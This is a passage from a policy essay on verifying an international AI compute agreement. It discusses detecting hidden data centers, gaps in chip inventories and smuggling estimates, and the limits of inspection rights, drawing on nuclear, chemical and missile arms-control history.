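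Construction and maintenance would be much more visible. Only the 14 to 17 countries that can build full-sized submarines have shipyards suited to making large pressure vessels. About 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site needs. These ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off. Baker and colleagues add that a state might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of underwater data centers, and its staff could report the job.

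Teague and colleagues concluded that a state would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Trucks could deliver the equipment in ordinary shipments, technicians could reach the site, and workers could come and go without raising suspicion. Other countries might find such a site more easily once it was running, but they would be less likely to notice its construction. That judgment is persuasive, although they did not model sites on land in the same detail.

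### People who know about the site

Someone who has worked at a hidden data center can name the building and explain what it is for, which no satellite can do. The chance that someone will talk depends on how many people know, and how willing each of them is to take the risk. If *n* people each have a probability *p* of disclosing the project, independently of one another, then

P(at least one disclosure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

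Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's enormous site in Abilene, Texas, needed a few thousand construction workers for around two years. If each person who knew about a secret project independently had a 0.1 percent chance of disclosing it (an invented value for *p*), the chance of at least one disclosure among 3,000 people would be 95 percent. Among 85 people, the number of core contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4, it would be 8 percent.

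The formula probably overstates the risk to a secret state project. The project's managers would choose loyal people and watch them, and most builders would not know the work was illegal. They might know only that they had installed a lot of cooling in a warehouse. Wasil and colleagues report that three informants shared $83 million for exposing misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch, but even a reward that large might not persuade these workers to come forward.

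Interviews could get information from people who would never volunteer it. Baker and colleagues propose limiting questions to a narrow, agreed scope to protect trade secrets. Colluding employees would have to lie consistently, possibly many times. But inspectors can interview only people they know about. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations and refuse to help with them. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it could also become informants.

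Intelligence agencies can intercept messages or break into computer networks without the suspected state's cooperation. These methods can reveal small sites as well as large ones, and may show what the chips are used for. Analysts are most likely to mistake a secret military computing center that breaks no rule for a hidden site that does. A careful state would keep the hidden site off outside networks and send instructions by courier. This is harder when a training run is split across several sites that must exchange data.

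Baker and colleagues would leave the search for hidden data centers to national intelligence agencies, which have decades of experience. States would also be reluctant to let an international body spy on them. Countries without strong agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. However, if an agency won't reveal its source, other governments may suspect that it invented the evidence.

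### How much of the dispute is about size

Many people argue that governments could not hide the computing needed for advanced AI. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, describes large-scale AI computing as detectable, and Epoch AI argued when it launched its database that massive chillers are hard to hide. These views are mostly compatible with the doubts of Scher and Thiergart, which concern clusters of about 5,000 chips that would be much harder to notice.

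| What an observer might notice | 100,000 H100s | 5,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers like those at Google's Omaha site | 5 | a quarter of one |
| Server racks | about 3,100 | about 160 |
| Cost of building and equipment, at Epoch AI's average | $4 billion | $200 million |
| Warming of a river that carries 100 cubic meters a second | 0.3°C | 0.02°C |

Some disagreement remains about whether even large hidden projects can be found. Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could, with difficulty, secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts for a run divided among many sites. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an agreement has to cover small data centers. They expect satellites and intelligence to show only in broad terms what another state is doing, such as how much it invests in computing and power.

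Some secret projects would be large enough in total to attract attention. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, background work for the proposed regime between the United States and China, cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection. On GB200 servers, that project would need about 1.5 gigawatts of power. In one place, it would be larger than Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, if Horinger has 7 percent of its capacity, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports. Divided into clusters of 5,000 H100-equivalents, the project would occupy 300 sites of about 5 megawatts each. Each site would be hard to find, but the state would have to avoid mistakes at all 300.

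Searching for smaller sites also produces more false alarms, because there are more of them to check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 500 industrial sites drawing more than 100 megawatts and 20,000 drawing around 7. If analysts wrongly suspected 1 percent of each, they would have 5 large sites or 200 small ones to investigate. At the MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, inspectors could visit the large sites within months but would need ten years for the small ones. A second, independent detection method with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would reduce the 200 to about 10. Inspectors could visit that many within a year, which is the best argument for combining weak methods.

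Even if the limit on training stays high, inspectors will have to find smaller sites as computing becomes more energy-efficient. The 80,000 H100s that could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year would draw about 110 megawatts, which is within the range where satellite analysis works best. At the efficiency that Epoch projects for Omaha in 2028, the same computing would draw only 42 megawatts.

The time available to find a site also depends on its size. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from plan to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and for much of that time builders are clearing land and pouring concrete in the open. Other countries therefore have a good chance of seeing a new site for 100,000 chips before it runs. Installing 5,000 chips in an existing factory, however, might take a few weeks and change nothing outside. If a site was finished before the agreement began,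 nobody was watching for its construction, but analysts could still search archived images of land sites for signs of it.

Once the chips are switched on, inspectors must find the site and stop the training run before it exceeds the limit. If 100,000 H100s need ten months to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors who found the site by its heat after three months could still stop the run. The same chips would reach a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. Thermal images and power readings would probably arrive too late to prevent that violation, so inspectors would have to find the site while the state was still building or equipping it.

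## How many chips a worldwide inventory would miss

A complete chip inventory would spare inspectors much of the search for hidden data centers, because it would show that too few chips were missing to matter. But suppose factories have made 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 98 percent of them. The missing 200,000 would be enough for two clusters of 100,000, each as large as the world's largest AI data center in September 2024, by Epoch AI's estimates. The world now has several times 10 million H100-equivalents, and the record of American export controls suggests that losing track of only 2 percent would be a good result.

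### How many AI chips exist

Nobody keeps an official count of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates sales from company earnings, analysts' reports and the press, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, treats 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of about 22 million. According to its *AI chips*, computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach roughly 50 million by late 2026, though the inputs are so rough that it could be 40 or 65 million.

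Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the total, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's chips have grown especially fast, from about 183,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2024 to 2 million in the same quarter two years later. Seventy-two percent of the computing sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. The country figures rely on customs records, so they could miss chips smuggled onward from the country where they officially arrived.

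With 50 million H100-equivalents in existence, an inventory that missed 2 percent would miss 1 million, nearly as many as there are in Colossus 2, the largest data center today. About 80,000 could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest proposed limit on training, in a year. To keep the number missed below that, inspectors would have to lose track of fewer than about one H100-equivalent in 625.

These estimates are too rough to check an inventory that closely. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90 percent ranges extend above and below the central figure by a factor of about 1.5. Nvidia's sales are the best documented, but even there the range for H100s and H200s sold in the last quarter of 2024 runs from 580,000 to 797,000. The difference of 217,000 chips would fill two clusters of 100,000. Epoch is least confident about its estimates for Amazon, and it leaves out smaller chip designers and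 doesn't subtract chips that have gone out of service.

Inspectors under an agreement would have factory records, so they wouldn't need to estimate output from revenue. They could still use outside estimates to catch a company that had omitted half its output from those records, but not one that had omitted 2 percent.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smuggling gives some idea of how many chips drop out of their suppliers' records. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure most likely comes from Epoch AI, whose median estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk published a similar number, 452,000, but in H100-equivalents. Epoch's median in that unit is 660,000, because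 many of the smuggled chips were faster than H100s.

Epoch reached its estimate in two ways. One starts from indictments and investigative journalism:

chips smuggled ≈ chips allegedly diverted × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected.

Nobody knows the detection rate, meaning the share of smuggled chips that shows up in known cases. Epoch's researchers assumed it was probably between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the H100-equivalents in the known cases arrived, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply a total of about 190,000, and a rate of 10 percent would imply 1.5 million.

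The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, but the top of each range is about nine or ten times the bottom, so the similar medians offer limited reassurance. The dealer method also relies heavily on an earlier study by the think tank CNAS, so it's unsurprising that their estimates for 2024 are close, at 140,000 chips in CNAS (2025) and 169,000 from Epoch.

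Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the computing in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Super Micro of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that passed most of them on to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* dates the arrests to March 2026. According to the indictment, the buyer could not store or use so many servers. A visit to its premises might have shown this much earlier. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before prosecutors made the allegations public.

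The other case, which resembles a small chip inventory, concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000, leaving 50,000, or 37 percent, unaccounted for. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch's model allows that none of those chips may have gone to China. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia Probes Jensen Huang Over China Espionage Claims*, reported that the Commerce Department opened an investigation after inspectors found sealed Nvidia equipment at Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia, which suggested that the equipment was bound for somewhere else.

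Lawmakers are asking whether Nvidia itself skirted the export rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026). The company had earlier said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (FDD, 2026). Whatever the investigations find, an inventory that relied on a manufacturer to check its own customers would have an obvious weakness.

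Financial records and paperwork revealed smaller schemes. In November 2025 prosecutors accused four people of running a front company in Florida that had received $4 million in wire transfers from Chinese firms. A month later they announced the breakup of a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s (Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, 2025). C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese procurement notices and trade records to find 56 restricted chips bought by universities and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Public records can evidently reveal quite small purchases, but these finds are tiny compared with the estimated total.

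Epoch points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This helps prosecutors more than it would help treaty inspectors, since a state could finish a forbidden training run before anyone worked out where the chips had gone.

### Why smuggling is an imperfect guide

Smuggled chips are missing from American records, but they aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Selling them within China is legal, and many are probably in ordinary data centers. If China joined an agreement, it could require owners to register these chips, and an amnesty for past smuggling would encourage them to comply. The inventory might then include a large share of the 660,000.

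The known chip smugglers were companies and brokers seeking profit. They had to advertise to find customers, which is how reporters found them. A government building a secret data center could buy chips quietly and keep them. It could also falsify the national register that a private smuggler would have to evade.

Some chips are neither installed in a data center nor smuggled. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Together they have nearly as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. Inspectors who counted only installed chips would miss the entire stockpile, so an inventory would have to cover warehouses too.

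### What location checks can add

*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, favored signal-delay checks as the cheapest way to catch diverted chips. One likely reason is that an inspector's visit covers one building on one day, whereas a server can query every chip there repeatedly. CSET recommends relying mainly on these checks and adding a small number of visits. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the method still has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. The aim is to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, so that officials can break up large smuggling rings. Export controls can achieve that even if many chips get through, but an inventory that missed the same number would fail.

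Nvidia has begun to use location checks for its customers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company will require them of foreign "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI chips, but has given no start date. Nvidia's tool covers 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the roughly 20 million that Epoch has counted worldwide. The same article cites CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse for inspectors to identify the building a chip is in.

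A chip that doesn't reply is harder to interpret, because it may be in a hidden data center with no outside connection, in a crate, or broken. If 1 percent of 20 million chips were offline for innocent reasons on a given day, inspectors would have to account for 200,000 chips that didn't reply. They could narrow these down by requiring owners to report chips they had switched off and then visiting a sample. CSET's few physical inspections would be most useful for these visits.

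### What the law requires so far

Enforcement has become stricter since the Megaspeed investigations began. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes as the first policy response to the affair. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This is a different problem from smuggling, because an inventory would not miss chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia if they are in their recorded location.

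Congress may soon go further. Senators were considering three bills for the annual defense bill, including the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip measures for the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban could make smuggling more profitable, as Epoch thinks earlier restrictions did.

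Rehman found that periodic audits would satisfy the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March, even if they weren't random or at short notice. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow chips to replace missing ones, or move chips that shouldn't be there. Treaty inspectors would need to visit without warning, or count at several sites on the same day so that an owner couldn't show them the same chips twice.

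### Chips made before the count begins

Better export tracking does little to locate chips already sold, and the later a count begins, the more of them there are to find. A register started at the end of 2025 would have had to cover about 22 million H100-equivalents. One started now would have to cover about 50 million, and one started a year from now would have to cover 130 million if growth continued at the same rate. If inspectors missed 2 percent each time, they would miss 440,000 H100-equivalents in the first case, 1 million in the second and 2.6 million in the third.

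The gap would shrink as old chips failed, but that would take years. Epoch believes many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. A government that expected an agreement could also buy chips in advance and leave them unused until inspectors had finished their first count. Recording the owner and location of every new chip, even before governments agree on any limit, would therefore leave inspectors less to reconstruct later.

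### Chips made in China

Export records also miss chips that never cross a border. China is the most important case because it designs and manufactures its own AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing in China over the previous year, at least by the chips' rated speed. Official Nvidia exports had paused during that time.

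Estimates of Huawei's output are much less reliable than those for Nvidia. Epoch's data show 112,500 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, in each of the first three quarters of 2024, presumably because Epoch had only a total for a longer period and divided it evenly. Because Epoch had no revenue figures for Huawei, it advises readers not to take its ranges for the company "too literally".

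No reliable count exists for 2026, but Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei intended to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Epoch rates a 910C at about 77 percent of an H100, so that would be roughly 460,000 H100-equivalents, without counting Huawei's other models. If Huawei made that many and China reported 20 percent fewer, the inventory would miss 92,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 0.2 percent of the world's stock, but enough to perform 10²⁷ FLOP within a year.

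With Nvidia's chips, inspectors can compare records from a Taiwanese factory, memory makers in South Korea, and buyers in dozens of countries, so a false figure would have to match all of them. Huawei's factories, packaging plants and customers are mostly in China, where one government could have them all report the same false number. To count Huawei's chips, inspectors would need to be inside the factories and reconstruct what was made there before inspections began.

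### How inspectors rebuilt South Africa's records

Nuclear inspectors had to do this in South Africa. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and that October it declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, including several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A pilot plant near Pretoria had produced the uranium between 1978 and 1990, outside IAEA safeguards. South Africa didn't mention that it had used much of the uranium in six nuclear bombs, which it had since dismantled. President F. W. de Klerk revealed this in March 1993.

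The inspectors wanted to know whether the plant had made more uranium than South Africa declared. Enrichment moves uranium-235 from one place to another without creating any, so the plant's accounts had to balance:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in products + uranium-235 in waste + losses.

Adolf von Baeckmann, Garry Dillon and Demetrius Perricos, who took part in the work, described it in *Nuclear verification in South Africa*. Inspectors compared the plant's old accounting and operating records with the material still on hand. The first calculations showed apparent discrepancies, so they had to examine the plant's operation in much more detail. By September 1993, about two years after they started, the IAEA could report that it had found no sign of missing material.

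A small error in measuring waste can hide enough uranium for a bomb. Suppose a hypothetical plant has produced 300 tonnes of waste containing 0.45 percent uranium-235, but its records list 0.46 percent. The records then overstate the uranium-235 in the waste by 30 kilograms, which is more than the IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency accepted that some uncertainty about South Africa was unavoidable after so many years of production, and it did not draw its broader conclusion about the country until 2010.

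Even this result depended on the government's help. South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe it. It had destroyed many documents about the bombs themselves, but it kept the production records, let inspectors talk to the people who had run the program, and offered access to any place they reasonably asked to see. In North Korea, inspectors found a similar discrepancy, but the government kept them away from the evidence that might have explained it.

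Past chip production would be easier to reconstruct in some ways, because inspectors could match serial numbers against machines and would face nothing like uranium mixed into 300 tonnes of waste. But a chip factory could more easily falsify its accounts, because inspectors would depend on old records of how many chips worked. Yields of 30 percent and 60 percent may both be believable for a new product, and the higher one gives twice as many working chips. Genuine test records from the time would settle the question. If a factory had destroyed its scrap and altered its records, inspectors might never find out which yield was right.

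### How large a gap makes searching necessary

The table compares several possible gaps with the 80,000 H100-equivalents that could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

| Possible gap | H100-equivalents | Multiple of 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent of today's stock | 1,000,000 | 12.5 |
| Epoch's median for smuggling through 2025 | 660,000 | 8 |
| Low end of Epoch's range | 290,000 | 3.6 |
| 2 percent of a stock of 10 million | 200,000 | 2.5 |
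| Megaspeed's missing chips | 111,000 | 1.4 |
| A fifth of Huawei's planned 910C output for 2026 | 92,000 | 1.2 |

By every one of these estimates, the inventory would miss enough chips for someone to violate even the highest limit anyone has proposed. About 800 H100s could reach a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, and the smallest estimate is more than 100 times that number.

This is again the worst case, in which one owner has all the missing chips. One Chinese dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and hundreds of separate buyers couldn't easily combine their chips for a single run. Inspectors could tolerate a larger gap if they had good evidence that the missing chips were scattered like this. But they usually wouldn't know who had the chips, and a government could gather them.

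Errors in the production records could widen the gap further. At today's stock, a 1 percent error could hide another 500,000 H100-equivalents. An inventory could replace searching only under a limit as high as 10²⁷ FLOP, and only if the gap and the possible production error together came to less than about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Nothing in the record of export controls suggests that inspectors could get that close for chips already sold. They might for new chips if they had people in every factory, including China's.

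## How much searching states would accept

If a chip inventory could miss enough chips to violate the limits, inspectors need some right to search for them. Inspectors will have only the rights that governments agree to and keep honoring. Governments with no banned weapons to hide have still turned inspectors away, and governments have also negotiated strong inspection rights that they never used.

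### Why a state with nothing to hide might refuse

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons because inspections would reveal too much. Such an agreement could keep the same balance of power and save both sides money. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why these agreements are rare, since a state could prove its honesty by letting its rival look anywhere. But an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

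An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions at once:

detection needed to deter cheating ≤ detection the inspected state can safely allow.

Suppose that deterring violations requires a 60 percent chance of detecting them, but any chance above 40 percent requires access that would expose too many secrets. Then the two sides cannot reach an agreement, even though both want one.

Their model also shows what determines the left side. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, a state will not cheat as long as

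[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects one that hasn't succeeded yet. *S* is the most the state could lose if the deal collapsed, *G* is what it would gain by succeeding, and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If λ is 10 percent, a 33 percent chance of detection is enough to deter an attempt. If λ is 20 percent, the chance of detection must be 88 percent. A violation that takes a few thousand chips and two months therefore requires much more intrusive inspection than one that takes 100,000 chips and most of a year.

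The model assumes that success becomes public at once, because the state will want to use its new strength in bargaining. But a government might keep a secretly trained AI system to itself, in which case detection would have to be better than the formula suggests.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Spies and newspapers could count battleships, which took years to build in the open, so nobody needed inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and checking them would have required visits. Britain resisted such visits partly because they would have revealed how few war supplies it had. Large data centers, like battleships, can be counted without inspectors, but finding 5,000 chips in a rented factory would probably require visits, as checking aircraft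 production would have.

Iraq after 1991 is the most troubling case. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security service that protected him. That service had also been in charge of hiding the weapons programs, so inspectors had good reason to question it. But Iraq had reason to refuse, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the war of 2003. Under Baker and colleagues' rule, other states may presume the worst of a state that refuses an inspection, which could lead to the same mistake.

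The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but we can't tell from that figure how much of the spending better-designed inspections would have prevented.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three.

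The two sides had earlier been much further apart. According to Time's chronology of the talks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev dropped this opposition to any inspections in a letter to President Kennedy on December 19, 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. In April 1963 the American and British ambassadors took a compromise to Moscow. A press report at the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described it as probably 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

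That was close to three, but the two sides never agreed on a number. Khrushchev often argued that more than three inspections would amount to spying, and Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many they needed, as the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

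If instruments picked up 50 ambiguous tremors a year and one was a secret test, three randomly chosen inspections would have a 6 percent chance of including the test site, and seven would have a 14 percent chance. So both sides would have relied mainly on other evidence to choose the sites.

The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, and both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years. Negotiators on AI could make a similar choice by limiting only training runs so large that satellites would probably reveal the data center. This might win agreement, but smaller runs would stay legal, and the models they produce become more capable every year.

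### The strongest search right, and why nobody has used it

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest search right in any worldwide arms treaty. Any member may request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, including a military base, and the accused state may not refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the convention's council can stop the inspection.

Yet no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without asking for one. No member asked for one even after a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, killing about 43 people. The convention's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), investigated in Syria through special missions instead. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against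 Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called the challenge procedure "uncharted territory". The OPCW has long kept inspectors ready for a challenge inspection, a duty that its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) traces to a request from members in 2003.

Sudan is the current test. In 2025 the United States formally concluded that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, and Human Rights Watch (2025) called on all members to support a challenge inspection. In September 2026 the *Washington Post* published evidence of an alleged stockpile of 290 chemical munitions. Sudan denies the accusations. The National (2026) reports that several countries then asked Sudan for a formal clarification, a milder step than a challenge inspection. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports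 that the United States has demanded "unhindered, transparent access" for the OPCW. Sudan replied that it had invited American experts to investigate and that Washington hadn't answered. At the end of November, allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) described continuing calls for an investigation but no request for a challenge inspection.

The OPCW (2025) reminded members that its staff cannot begin an investigation unless a state asks for one. A state that asks takes several risks. Its request must describe the suspected violation, according to the treaty annex published by the Federation of American Scientists, and that may reveal how the state found out. Human Rights Watch was still urging Washington to publish the evidence behind its sanctions. If inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the accused government can say they cleared it. The accused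 government can also request an inspection of the accuser.

Habit may also make states reluctant to request inspections. Trapp (2019) found in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that when members fell behind on paperwork or legislation, the OPCW didn't call it non-compliance, to avoid political animosity. That worked well for administrative failures, but members got used to settling problems quietly, and a challenge inspection is a public accusation.

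For AI, an easier voting rule would therefore not be enough. A yearly quota of short-notice visits might help more, because a state that used its quota would not be accusing anyone. New START inspections worked this way, but only at declared sites. Governments would probably be less willing to accept unexplained visits to undeclared sites.

### What a visit to a data center could give away

The most valuable secret in many data centers is a model's weights. An inspector can't memorize them, but someone who connected a device to the right machine might copy them. Inspectors searching for hidden chips don't need to touch a running machine, so the host could reasonably insist on supplying or checking all the equipment they carry.

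Inspectors could also learn secrets just by walking through a data center. The cabling shows how the operator connects its chips, and the cooling and rack layout show how densely it can pack them. A rival could work out from a count of the chips how large a model the site could train. The position of transformers and switches would help anyone planning to sabotage the building.

States would be least willing to accept searches of military bases and intelligence facilities. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most dangerous to a state where other secrets are "colocated" with whatever the agreement limits. A military may plan operations, analyze intercepted messages or design weapons on the same data center chips that could train a forbidden model. Even a record of when the chips were busy could reveal that a government was preparing for a crisis. Switching everything off during a visit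 would hide the work, but then a rival could interrupt military computing just by requesting an inspection.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran illustrates the usual compromise. Coe and Vaynman point out that it allowed comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. They think critics were wrong to condemn the deal for this, since Iran might not have signed a stricter one. A similar exemption would be riskier in an AI agreement, because a state could carry out an entire training run at a military base with enough chips and electricity. Iran could not have built a weapon at its exempt bases without nuclear material, which inspectors were monitoring elsewhere.

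Managed access could begin outside a base's fence. A cluster large enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year would need about 110 megawatts, so inspectors could rule out most bases by examining the incoming power lines and checking for large generators, without seeing anything else. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a violator would need only 800 chips and about 1.1 megawatts. Many bases use that much power for ordinary purposes, so inspectors would have to go inside. A low limit on training therefore requires more intrusive inspections of bases, where states will accept the least intrusion.

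Governments could also agree to keep AI chips off military sites. Inspectors would then only have to check bases for these chips, and would not need to know what the chips were computing. But armed forces that want to use AI would have to run it in declared data centers, where monitors might learn about it, and inspectors would still have to enter the bases.

A more realistic version might let each country keep a few military computing halls that inspectors could count but not monitor, as long as the halls together held too few chips to reach the compute limit quickly. Forty thousand H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest proposed limit, so an exemption of that size might be tolerable under that limit. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the equivalent exemption would be 400 chips, which no major military would accept.

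### Searches, instruments and registers compared

Searching for hidden data centers may be no more intrusive than monitoring declared ones. Twenty challenge inspections a year, each by ten inspectors for three days, would take 600 inspector-days. Keeping two inspectors at each of 100 declared sites around the clock, in three shifts a day, would take about 219,000.

| | Searches | Permanent instruments at declared sites | Universal chip register |
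|---|---|---|---|
| Places affected | A few, which the other side picks | Every declared site | Every owner of covered chips |
| Main secrets at risk | Whatever else is in the building | Models, training methods, patterns of use | Total computing capacity; locations, including military ones |
| How long the exposure lasts | Days | Years | Years |
| How the state can protect itself | Managed access, on short notice | Move other work out beforehand; let instruments report only agreed results | Restrict who sees the entries |

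A state knows roughly what instruments at a declared site will reveal because it can prepare the site, but it can't prepare every building in the country for a search. Governments may therefore object more to 600 inspector-days of searching than to hundreds of times as many at sites they have chosen. Private companies might prefer searches, since monitoring would put instruments beside their most valuable models every day.

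A register would disturb owners the least, but it would give a rival a fairly complete picture of a country's computing. A state might agree to report only the total number of its military chips, but inspectors would then not know where to go to check it.

### When more assurance creates a new problem

Daley argues that these difficulties can make one another worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and monitor them. Each measure that makes one side more confident may also reveal valuable information about the other. Limiting what is revealed leaves some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI can increase the risk of exposure, because software that is better at spotting violations in the monitoring data is also better at finding other secrets in it. A state would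 have to consider what a rival's future models might extract from power readings that look harmless today.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles suggests that states can avoid Daley's problem when an instrument can establish one narrow fact without revealing much else. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections on their own territory either. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaty's later success partly to a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The sensor improved both assurance and secrecy. Counting chips may be a narrow enough task for this approach, but working out what running chips are computing is harder to do without revealing other information.

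In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) draws a different lesson from nuclear arms control, arguing that the main obstacles to verification have been political and that good verification avoids worst-case thinking. By that standard, it would be a mistake to reject a chip inventory just because one owner might conceivably hold every missing chip. Inspectors could instead ask how likely that was, given what intelligence agencies and informants had found.

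How far this advice applies to AI depends on what a single violation could do. Coe and Vaynman note that limiting a capable state to 100 nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter less when the state already has many. An agreement to slow the development of somewhat better models can likewise tolerate some cheating. MIRI's researchers, however, want an agreement in order to prevent the worst case, a technology that they think could kill everyone.

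### Whether a shared danger would change what states accept

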